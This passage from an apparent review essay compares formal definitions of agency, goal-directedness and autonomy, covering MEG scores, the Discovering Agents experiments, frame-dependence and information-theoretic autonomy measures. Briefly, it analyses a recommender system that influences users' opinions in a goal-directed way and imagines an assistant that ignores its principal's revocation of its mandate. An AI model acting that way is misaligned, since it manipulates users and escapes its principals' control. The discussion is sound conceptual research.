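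The list of devices need not be chosen by hand. It can include every possible computer program, with a program n bits long given the weight 2⁻ⁿ so that shorter programs count more. But one of these programs is a general-purpose planner that can turn any goal into behaviour. If it is 1,000 bits long, anything describable as an agent is also describable as a device with at most 1,000 more bits, however complicated its behaviour. This limits how much evidence for agency any behaviour can provide. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to compute. However, everything might then look like an agent, because agent descriptions are not penalised for the time that planning takes. The researchers propose to compensate by penalising agents too, for instance by counting the length of the goal twice. This is workable, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

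### How much a goal helps prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) calculate how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a score rather than a probability. Calculating it requires a causal model of the situation, a choice of which variables are decisions, the system's actual policy and a utility function, but not a list of devices.

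The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming any habits that the goal does not require.
2. Work out how well each of these policies predicts the system's actual choices, by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gives them.
3. Take the best predictor and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

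For a single decision with n options, this comes to

MEG = max over β of [ average of log₂ P_β(choice) ] − log₂(1/n)

where P_β(choice) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the choice). The number β represents how rational the system is. At 0 it chooses at random, at large positive values it nearly always chooses the best option, and at large negative values it nearly always chooses the worst.

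The mover's MEG can be calculated by treating each step as a separate decision, worth +1 if it goes towards the food and −1 if it goes away, with the food equally often at either end. If the mover heads for the food 90 per cent of the time, the best predictor is a policy that does the same, with β of about 1.1. Its average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or −0.47. A uniform guess scores −1, so the mover's MEG is 0.53 bits per decision. (The probability of its first six steps was also 0.53, but this is a coincidence.) A mover that always heads for the food scores 1 bit, the most possible with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues' original example is a mouse that heads for cheese 80 per cent of the time. They use natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is about 0.28 bits.

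The device that always moves right scores 1 bit if the food is always on the right. If the food is at each end half the time, the device moves towards it only half the time and scores 0. So a high score means little unless the system has faced situations where reaching the goal requires different actions.

MEG has some properties that a good measure should have. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number does not change the score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a simpler method, which puts the utilities straight into the formula for P_β and keeps β fixed, lacks this property. Under that method, doubling the utilities would make a mouse that always goes for the cheese seem more goal-directed. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

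When a system's goal is unknown, a computer can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards it. As they widened the goal from one square to three, the score of the best policy for the known goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would now succeed by luck. (With four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9.) When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares, as if only those mattered. The search can miss the best utility function, so the score it finds is only a minimum. With the one-square goal, it averaged 34.3, below the known goal's 37.8, even though it could have settled on that goal.

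A mover that *avoids* the food 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and that is the same in both cases. They note that one could give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

The comparison with chance causes a more serious problem. If a rock on a slope is modelled as having two options, "up" and "down", it gets the full 1 bit for the goal of low height, because it always goes down. Gravity predicts the rock's movement equally well, but MEG does not take rival explanations into account. Orseau's method avoids this mistake if gravity is on the list of devices. Defenders of MEG could reply that nobody should treat a rock's direction as a decision, but then the person setting up the model excludes the rock before any measurement.

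MEG also has trouble distinguishing final goals from means. Suppose the mover can be fed only by reaching one end of the line. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its score for reaching that end must be at least as high as its score for being fed. This helps an observer who suspects a long-term goal, because signs of it should appear in the system's near-term behaviour. But the score alone doesn't show whether the mover wants food or wants to be at that end for its own sake.

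Comparing MEG scores between systems also needs care, because the maximum score depends on how many options a system has. A chess position with 32 legal moves allows a score of up to 5 bits, while a thermostat that can only switch on or off can never score more than 1 bit per decision, but this difference does not make the chess program more of an agent. Scores also depend on which situations a system gets into, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if a different first move leads them to different parts of the world. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is why MacDermott and colleagues say there is little point in scoring a language model for its own text. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score may only mean that the observer chose the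 wrong ones.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. Someone who considers only what a rock does could conclude that one exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

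Researchers can apply this definition only if they can experiment on the system. They list the relevant variables, then change how one variable affects another and give the system a chance to learn about the change. In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can choose to go left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

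The experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse learns to go left. Next, they go back to putting the cheese mostly on the right, but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The mouse again learns to go left, because that is now the best way to reach the right. Its policy depends both on where the cheese is likely to be and on where its steps take it.

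Further experiments distinguish the mouse's ends from its means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Finally, the experimenters remove every effect of the mouse's choice. If its policy still changed whenever they altered the ice or the cheese, the change would serve no goal, and the mouse's movement would not count as a decision. The whole procedure produces a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and shows which decisions belong to the same agent.

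This procedure can distinguish the two movers that nobody could tell apart by watching. The experimenters could reverse the floor, so that every attempt to step right carries the mover left. A mover with a fixed rule of stepping towards the food will keep trying to do so and travel away from it. One that learns to step the other way has changed its policy because its actions have different effects, and is therefore an agent in Kenton's sense. Moving the food isn't enough if the mover can see it, because a mover with the fixed rule would also turn towards the new position.

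Kenton and colleagues count human beings as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions now have different consequences. They do not count a thermostat on its own. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about such a heater, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, a program trained by trial and reward usually stops learning once training is over, so they count the program together with its training process as an agent, but not, in general, the finished program alone. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

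The definition has helped to correct an earlier analysis of a system that recommends content by predicting clicks from a model of the user. That analysis concluded that the system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the model came from. If developers trained the model on past users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and the system would adapt its recommendations. It would therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. This is a modest result about one kind of system, but it gives critics of formalisation an example of what an exact concept of agency can do for research, which they have asked for.

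Kenton and colleagues prove that the method labels everything correctly if every agent always chooses its best available policy. Under weaker conditions the method still finds every decision, but it may also find some that aren't there. It also wrongly labels two agents with a single shared goal, such as a person and a robot assistant, as one agent. This might be an advantage for an ant colony, which some people already think of as one agent. If every ant's decisions serve the same goal, the method would attribute them all to a single agent.

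MacDermott and colleagues criticise *Discovering Agents*, which two of them also worked on, for not specifying which variables describe the rules of a situation and which describe the events in it. In the mouse example, the method finds an agent only if the rules have their own variables. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a score to a yes-or-no verdict. But they admit that MEG may not be reliable in new circumstances, whereas the main strength of *Discovering Agents* is that it tests what happens when circumstances change. This testing partly answers Shah's objection, but only for the changes that someone has actually tried.

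### The recurring cases

The table applies the three definitions to seven cases. "Stated" marks a verdict the researchers give, and "derived" marks one worked out here from their definitions. The derived verdicts are less certain because most depend on how one describes the system.

| Case | Orseau and colleagues: agent or device | MacDermott and colleagues: score for a goal | Kenton and colleagues: adapts to new consequences |
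|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Agent (derived) | Above zero for many goals (derived) | Agent (stated) |
| Rock | Device (stated) | Maximum for low height, if its direction counts as a decision (derived) | Not an agent (stated for a rock blocking a pipe) |
| Thermostat | Borderline (stated) | Up to 1 bit per decision for a steady temperature (derived) | Not an agent alone, but an agent with its designers (stated) |
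| Bacterium | Borderline, if a short rule describes how it swims (derived) | Above zero for reaching food (derived) | Not an agent alone if its rule is fixed, but perhaps with its evolution (derived) |
| Ant colony | Agent, if the goal of a short route is simpler than the rules the ants follow (derived) | Above zero for using a short route (derived) | Agent, if it changes its policy when routes have different effects (derived) |
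| Chess program | Agent (derived from the verdict on AlphaGo's network) | High for winning (derived) | Not an agent if its policy is fixed, but an agent if it learns new rules and replans (derived) |
| Corporation | Agent, if profit predicts its conduct better than a list of routines does (derived) | Above zero for profit, if its choices tend to raise or lower it (derived) | Agent (stated for a firm setting prices) |

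The definitions differ most clearly on game-playing programs with fixed policies. Such a program may be very easy to predict from its goal, so Orseau's method would probably classify it as an agent and MEG would probably give it a high score. Under Kenton's definition it is not an agent, because it would make the same moves even if winning and losing were swapped. Both results seem reasonable, because the program's behaviour suits a goal but the program cannot adjust if the way to reach that goal changes. People and firms tend to have both goal-suited behaviour and the ability to adjust it, which may be why everyday talk of agency rarely separates the two properties.

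The definitions seem to disagree about fixed policies in a regular way, as the smell tests do, which suggests that they measure separate quantities rather than the same quantity with errors. Seven cases, most of them worked out by hand, aren't enough to confirm this.

### Whether agency depends on the frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame, meaning a set of commitments about where the system ends, what causes what, which goals count and what counts as adapting. They start from four conditions for agency, based on work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. They try to show that whether a system meets each condition depends on the chosen frame.

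The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the problem of boundaries. For some activities it makes sense to treat the stick as part of the person, and for others as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and which policy is best for the program may depend on where the boundary is.

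Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision made for the sake of correct readings, and the thermometer is neither a decision nor a goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only correctness makes it the goal. Kenton and colleagues think each description is reasonable for some purpose.

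Goals present a different difficulty, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such trivial goals, an observer has to add a principle, such as preferring simple goals or useful ones.

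Their last condition, adaptation, is just as open to interpretation. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. This counts as adaptation if any change of output is enough, but not if the thermostat has to change the rule it follows. The first standard is closer to the everyday idea of responding to the world, while the second is closer to learning and to Kenton's definition.

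Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself depends on the frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, say they have neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. The line-mover partly supports their conclusion, since the same six steps gave 97, 51 or 34 per cent depending on the devices listed and the priors.

But they go further and call the choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow, because two frames can give different answers without being equally good. Before the food moved, treating the mover as a device that always goes right gave better predictions than treating it as a food-seeking agent. After the food moved, those predictions were wrong. The fixed rule of stepping towards the food still predicted correctly, but it could fail when the floor was reversed. New evidence can therefore rule out some frames, although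 there may always be several left.

The problem of boundaries is also less serious than it seems. A thermostat and a thermostat with its designers are two different systems, so one can be an agent without the other being one, just as a suitcase can weigh more full than empty. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone, because the other conditions also depend on choices. That is fair, but experiments help most to separate good choices from bad ones when the choices concern goals and adaptation.

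Physics has exact concepts that depend on a frame, such as speed. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour through a train moving at 100 has a speed of 5 relative to the train and about 105 relative to the track. Agency could likewise be a property that a system has relative to a stated frame. But physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting a judgement about agency. Someone who knows the mover's score with food as its goal and the line as its world would have to work out the score for a different frame from scratch.

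Frame-dependence therefore rules out a definition that takes only a system as input and returns a single correct verdict. The three definitions above are unaffected because they already require choices about goals, variables or explanations, though the papers could state these choices more fully. Two people who argue about the thermostat might then discover that one of them is including its designers. In Carnap's terms, the new concept is more exact but less similar to the everyday one, which people apply without mentioning a frame. The everyday concept may have a default frame, in which bodies are the boundaries and the goals are familiar ones such as food and safety. That would help explain why people readily agree about dogs but argue about corporations.

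Explicit frames can also be abused. Suppose a plumber chose the rock that blocks a pipe. Anyone who includes the plumber in the system can then call the rock an agent, because the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. A company could similarly choose a frame that makes its software look like an agent or a mere tool, whichever suited it. One safeguard is to fix the frame before measuring and to report how the verdict changes under other reasonable frames.

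Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop Dennett's test of usefulness into a principle for choosing frames, so that the best frame is the one that most helps an observer predict or explain the system. This would rule out treating a rock as an agent with the goal of being recognised as a rock, since the supposed goal adds nothing to what physics can predict. But the choice would still depend on the observer, because a frame that saves a person a great deal of work might be no use to Dennett's Martians.

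## How agency relates to autonomy and goals

People say that an agent acts "on its own" and that a remote-controlled car does not, which makes autonomy sound like part of what agency means. Acting on one's own can mean being free of outside control, having one's own goals, endorsing one's own desires or keeping oneself in existence, and a system can do one of these without the others. In *Autonomy*, her introduction to a journal issue devoted to clarifying the concept, Boden (2008) calls autonomy a buzz-word and warns that the clarifications may not be consistent with one another.

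### Four kinds of autonomy

Independence from outside control comes in degrees, because anything that responds to its surroundings is partly influenced by them. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) describes agency as the extent to which a system's internal mechanisms, rather than external influences, determine its actions. On this view agency is one aspect of autonomy, so an agent must have some autonomy, though it may have very little freedom. A prisoner, for example, is still an agent because he chooses among the actions that the prison walls leave open to him.

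Fulda requires an agent to have its own goals. The goals of a thermostat or a guided missile come from its designers, whereas an organism's goals come from the organism itself, so Fulda counts only the organism as an agent. Having its own goals can't mean that an agent chooses them all, since bacteria don't choose to seek food and people don't choose to be thirsty.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects, and many philosophers would say he lacks autonomy. But Frankfurt did not require an agent to endorse the desires it acts on. He used the word "wanton" for a being that doesn't care which of its desires wins, and he thought young children and all non-human animals were wantons.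 In his view, caring which desire wins is what makes someone a person, but wantons still act and may reason well about how to get what they want.

Biologists use "autonomy" to mean self-maintenance. A living cell builds the membrane that holds its chemistry together, and the chemistry supplies the materials for the membrane. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez start their account of autonomy from this idea in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (2008). Fulda explains that some philosophers of biology define agency as the capacity of a self-maintaining system to interact with its environment in ways that preserve its own organisation. A chess program is not an agent in this sense because it doesn't keep itself running.

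### Three conditions for agency

The best-known definition of this kind is by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*. Abel and colleagues adapted it for their argument about frames. It has three conditions:

1. *Individuality.* The system defines its own boundary and does not depend on an observer to draw one.
2. *Interactional asymmetry.* The system and its environment affect each other, but the system is an active source of what happens between them.
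3. *Normativity.* The system regulates this activity according to norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A thermostat fails the individuality condition because nothing it does determines whether the boiler is part of it, so an engineer can count the boiler either way. A bacterium meets the condition because it makes and repairs its own membrane. A person being knocked over by the wind fails the asymmetry condition because the wind is the source of the movement. A tremor is harder to exclude because it starts inside the person's own body, but it fails the third condition because the person isn't regulating it to achieve anything.

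The third condition also separates norms from laws of nature. A bacterium breaks a norm when it swims away from food, whereas a planet cannot break the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that in agents, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. A thermostat that leaves a room cold has also gone wrong, but by the standard of the people in the room.

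Barandiaran and colleagues think that even models of protocells, chemical systems simpler than any living cell, can meet all three conditions of the definition. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the conditions do not mention being alive. Tomczyk also argues that this approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show that groups of people, or people combined with machines, are autonomous agents in their own right. A corporation seems a reasonable candidate, since it recruits its own members and earns the money to pay them.

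Self-destructive actions are a problem for the definition, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent's activity contributes to sustaining it. A hunger striker is clearly acting, and so are the *Antechinus* males that mate themselves to death. One reply is that a pattern of behaviour can also maintain itself, even at the body's expense, as when smoking strengthens the habit of smoking. This is roughly what enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, mean by sensorimotor autonomy. But this reply doesn't account for someone who runs into a burning building for the first time and dies there. One could say that they were maintaining their identity as a decent person, but self-maintenance would then cover almost anything a person might care about.

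### Predicting a system from its own past

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a way to measure autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008). It uses mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a variable is its entropy, H, the average number of bits of information that someone gains by learning its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. For two variables X and Y,

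I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. If two lamps always go on and off together, and each is on half the time, seeing one removes the full bit of uncertainty about the other. If they flash independently, it removes none.

Now write S for a system's present state, S′ for its next state and E for the history of its environment. Bertschinger's first measure of autonomy is the mutual information between S and S′ for someone who already knows E:

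A = I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

The first term is low if the environment determines what the system does next, and the second is high if the system behaves randomly. A system therefore scores highly only if its own state, rather than the environment, determines what it does next.

A lamp that copies what a random signal was a moment earlier scores 0, because someone who knows the signal knows what the lamp will do, so both terms are 0. A lamp that goes on or off at random also scores 0, because both terms are 1 bit. A clock with only two states, tick and tock, scores 1 bit, the most that anything with two states can score. An observer who doesn't know which state comes next can't learn it from the environment, so the first term is 1 bit. Knowing the clock's present state removes all the uncertainty, so the second term is 0.

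A clock is not an agent, so the measure alone does not pick out agents. Even a coin lying on a table scores 1 bit if nobody has looked at it, because it will keep showing the same side. The coin is about the simplest possible memory, and Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

The score also depends on how much of the environment's history the observer knows. A thermostat that switches at 19 degrees scores 0, like the copying lamp. But many thermostats switch on below 18 degrees, switch off above 20 and otherwise stay as they are. Suppose the room is between 18 and 20 degrees half the time, and the heating is then equally likely to be on or off. Such a thermostat scores 0.5 bits for an observer who knows only the present temperature. It scores 0 for one who has followed the temperature since it was last outside that range, because the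 thermostat's state only records whether the room was last below 18 degrees or above 20. Albantakis asks whether memories of the environment should count towards autonomy at all. A person who steers by remembered landmarks seems more autonomous than one who follows signs, so discounting such memories completely looks too strict.

There is a further difficulty when a system also affects its environment, as a thermostat does by heating the room. According to *Autonomy*, the measure works well if the system cannot influence its surroundings and the two don't combine to produce effects that neither would predict alone. If the system fully controls its surroundings, it is better to ignore them and use I(S′; S). Between these extremes, the observations don't show whether the system or the environment is responsible. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*,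 show that one can divide the same total in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The first division credits the system with everything its own state predicts and assigns the remainder to the environment. The second credits the environment first and assigns the remainder to the system. For example, a lamp might change whenever a random signal is 1 and stay as it is whenever the signal is 0. Neither the lamp's current state nor the signal alone predicts anything about the lamp's next state, but together they determine it. The first division therefore assigns the whole bit of information to the signal, while the second assigns it to the lamp.

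*Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) presents this as a general weakness of measures based on correlation. To address it, Bertschinger and colleagues propose a causal version of their measure, which requires knowing how the parts interact. This version resolves the ambiguity about mutual influence, but it does not handle cases like the lamp, where the effect depends on a combination.

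Albantakis compared several measures on small neural networks that had evolved in a simulation to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest condition, the symbols always had the same meanings. In the two harder conditions, which used two and four symbols, the meanings varied between trials, so the most direct strategy was to work them out and remember them. Albantakis analysed the 97 of 150 networks that completed every path. The version of Bertschinger's measure she used was close to 0 in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the other two. With two symbols, the bit probably corresponds to remembering which one means right.

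The scores hardly varied within each condition, although the networks were wired quite differently, so the measure seems to reflect what the task requires and not how a particular network does it. A causal version of the measure, calculated by setting the networks to each of their possible states, varied much more. Albantakis also estimated how much each network's internal units contributed to causing its movements. This estimate is the closest to her description of agency, and it did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Independence from outside control may therefore be several quantities, at least in networks of this size.

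Krakauer and colleagues hope to use measures like these to discover individuals without deciding in advance what the individuals are. An observer would start with a few variables and keep adding more as long as the enlarged system predicted its own future better. An ant and its colony could then both count as individuals, to different degrees. But neither measure of autonomy can fall when the system gets bigger, so if everything slightly affects everything else, the system might keep growing until it included the whole world. Krakauer and colleagues therefore also check whether less new information flows in from outside as they expand the boundary. Even if this works, the observer finds the boundary by calculation, while Barandiaran and colleagues want the system to produce its own boundary.

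### What it takes to have a goal

A clock has no goal, so adding goals to the measure of autonomy might give a measure of agency. This requires deciding what it means to have a goal. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that purpose requires only feedback. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, detects the difference between its course and its target's position and acts to reduce it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) credits them with showing that a machine's structure could give it a purpose.

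Suppose a heating and cooling system measures the gap between the desired temperature and the actual one, then changes the temperature by k times the gap. The new gap is

new gap = (1 − k) × old gap

If the room is 5 degrees too cold and k is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 2.5 degrees and then to 1.25. If k is 2.5, the room becomes 7.5 degrees too hot and then 11.25 degrees too cold. In the second case, the system always corrects in the right direction, but it overcorrects and ends up further from the target each time.

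With the higher k, the system has a target and feedback, but it isn't goal-directed in the sense of tending to reach or keep some state. A marble in a bowl does have that tendency, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push, but it has no feedback because nothing in it compares its position with a target. So a definition based on mechanism and one based on behaviour can classify the same system in opposite ways. As Ferreira points out, feedback also explains only how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, not which of several possible targets becomes active.

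Goals can also be things that a system represents. A cat may wait by a mousehole when there is no mouse inside to provide feedback, but its brain might represent catching one. A chess program that searches ahead contains code that specifies what counts as winning. One can test for such a representation by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour reorganises around the new goal. However, a thermostat also passes this test when its dial is turned from 20 degrees to 22, so anyone who thinks that represented goals separate people from thermostats needs a stricter account of representation. Fulda accepts that the most familiar agents represent their goals mentally, but doesn't require this of organisms in general.

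A third option is to let an observer ascribe goals to anything whose behaviour those goals help to predict. Dennett's intentional stance does this, and maximum entropy goal-directedness does it with a score. Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so such ascriptions need a restriction. Fulda suggests a useful one, which is that ascribing a goal commits the observer to two kinds of claim. When a cheetah chases a gazelle, it would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, and it would have behaved differently in the same circumstances if it had had a different goal. The observer can in principle test these claims by changing the circumstances or the goal. For a marble, it is hard to say what changing the goal while keeping the circumstances the same would involve.

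### Goals from outside and control from inside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, accept that even a falling rock has a goal. They take two marks of goal-directedness from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, persistence (recovering from disturbances) and plasticity (succeeding from different starting points). Their field theory says that things can do both because a larger structure, or field, surrounds them and guides them wherever they are.

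Dung beetles are one of Babcock and McShea's main examples. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung needs to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball, and it steers by polarised light in the sky. It can walk round stones and still keep its course because the light is there wherever it goes. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, they could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea accept that a beetle needs its brain to use the light, but say that the brain alone has no information about which way to go.

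A rock falling down a well also meets the description, though only minimally. Gravity pulls it down from any point above the opening, and continues to do so if it bounces off the wall. DiFrisco and Gawne used gravity to argue that something can reliably end up somewhere without having a goal. Babcock and McShea accept that the rock has a goal and deny only that it is an agent.

Babcock and McShea see agency as a system's control of itself, which requires fields inside the system that direct its smaller parts. When a rip current carries a swimmer away from the shore, her movement is goal-directed, but she is not the agent of it. Another swimmer heads out to sea to escape some noisy children. Her wish for quiet directs her muscles, and since both are parts of her, she is directing herself. Babcock and McShea suggest that the wish may be a large pattern of activity in her brain that surrounds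 and guides the smaller centres controlling movement.

Babcock and McShea borrow a definition of control from Dennett, who attributes it to B. F. Skinner. On this definition, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Someone who throws dice causes the result but doesn't control it, because they can't reliably get a six. Babcock and McShea also use the definition to argue that agency is compatible with determinism, because someone who *could* reliably throw sixes would control the dice even if physics fixed their every decision.

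On Babcock and McShea's account, agency comes in degrees, depending roughly on how many levels of internal direction a system has and how many such hierarchies run in parallel. The rock has almost none. A bacterium has some because it controls its flagellum, the tail it swims with, and a beetle has more because it has separate systems for steering, avoiding obstacles and finding mates. People have the most. Hurricanes have a little, since the rotation of the whole storm shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it. This ranks systems roughly but doesn't yet measure their agency, because Babcock and McShea give no rule for counting fields and describe the link between internal complexity and agency as heuristic.

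Babcock and McShea make the surprising claim that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food nearby. *E. coli* alternates between straight runs and random tumbles, and makes longer runs when the concentration of food is rising. They think the food gradient partly controls the bacterium, so without it the bacterium's internal structures have more control. They also think a beetle wandering aimlessly with its eyes covered has more agency than one following the light. Philosophers who tie agency to self-maintenance would probably say the bacterium has less agency outside a gradient, because its swimming there does nothing to keep it alive. Babcock and McShea welcome their result. They think agency is not always good for an organism, which does best by giving up some of it to be guided by its environment.

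The claim is hard to reconcile with their own definition of control. A beetle that can see the sky can reliably get away from the dung when it needs to, so a change in its internal state changes where it ends up. With its eyes covered, it still controls its legs but not where it goes, so by the standard they apply to the dice, it has lost control over the outcome. The claim is true only if agency means that most of the causes of a movement lie inside the body, which is different from control over the outcome. Bertschinger's measure gives the claim limited support at best, because random tumbles are as unpredictable from the bacterium's own past as they are from its surroundings.

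### Working towards someone else's goals

A lawyer who argues a client's case pursues a goal that came from someone else, yet she is obviously an agent. Fulda could reply that the lawyer took the case to serve goals of her own, such as earning a living. A guided missile has no goals of its own, so Fulda would not call it an agent.

But the origin of a goal can't fully explain why we treat the bacterium and the missile differently, because the bacterium didn't choose its tendency to seek food. Natural selection gave it that tendency. A better reason is that finding food keeps the bacterium alive, while hitting a target destroys the missile. However, this reason relies on self-maintenance, so it faces the problem of the hunger striker again. Kenton and colleagues avoid the issue by asking only whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By that standard, a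 machine that learns new ways to achieve its owner's goals is an agent even if it has no other goals.

Ferreira separates agency from autonomy. To be an agent, a system needs perception, intent, a way to weigh what matters in the situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback. An agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, even if its goals originally came from outside, and delegated if somebody does. A mandate is an authorisation to act on someone's behalf, which that person, the principal, can revoke. An AI system that learns a game by playing against itself is therefore autonomous, while one that writes code for a developer is delegated. A personal assistant that has a standing mandate, keeps track of its user's situation and adapts to it is a special kind of delegated agent that Ferreira calls symbiotic.

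Ferreira distinguishes the principal from the owner, who keeps the system running and can shut it down. For example, a software company might run an assistant that acts under a customer's mandate. If the customer revokes the mandate, the assistant loses its authority to act for her but may keep running until the company shuts it down. An autonomous agent in this sense can therefore still have an owner who can turn it off, and Ferreira thinks it should, so that somebody remains responsible for it.

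The proposal is purely theoretical, and Ferreira, of the company Wyrde AI, intends it to guide the design of assistants. It clearly answers whether something can be an agent without autonomy, but it does so by making autonomy a legal or social status. A program could become autonomous because its principal revoked the mandate, without any change in its code or behaviour, and none of the measurements described above would detect this. That may be an advantage for deciding who is responsible for what a system does, since responsibility often depends on agreements between people, but it is a drawback for predicting what the system will do. The game-playing system counts as autonomous although engineers chose its game and what counts as winning, while an assistant that devises its own subgoals for months does not, provided that its user can still withdraw the mandate.

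A mandate can also exist without being effective. An assistant that ignores its principal's attempt to revoke its authority no longer has permission to act for her, but it is still acting. Ferreira says a system can "lose agency" if its behaviour drifts outside what it was authorised to do. This fits the legal sense of "agent", someone who acts on another's behalf, but not the sense in which an agent is anything that acts. An accountant who embezzles from a firm has stopped acting for the firm, but he is still acting, and he may have planned the embezzlement for years.

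## How agency relates to rationality and intelligence

An accountant who embezzles is an agent whether he plans it well or badly. Yet economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as something that has a utility function and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. If all agents were like this, or tended to become so, rationality would be part of agency or close to it. People who believe this usually cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

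### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome with some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. There are four axioms:

1. *Completeness.* For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
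3. *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
4. *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

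sum of P(outcome | X) × u(outcome) ≥ sum of P(outcome | Y) × u(outcome)

Suppose a chess player satisfies the axioms and prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing. We can assign a win utility 1 and a loss utility 0. To find the utility of a draw, we offer her a choice between a certain draw and a gamble that gives her a win with probability p and a loss otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at p = 0.6, a draw has utility 0.6, and by the theorem this number also fits her other choices. For example, she will prefer an even chance of a win or a draw (expected utility 0.8) to a 75 per cent chance of a win and otherwise a loss (0.75).

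She need not have heard of utility or do any such calculations. The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that an agent who violates them will come to satisfy them. It also doesn't limit what an agent wants, since a player who always preferred losing could satisfy all four axioms.

### Money pumps

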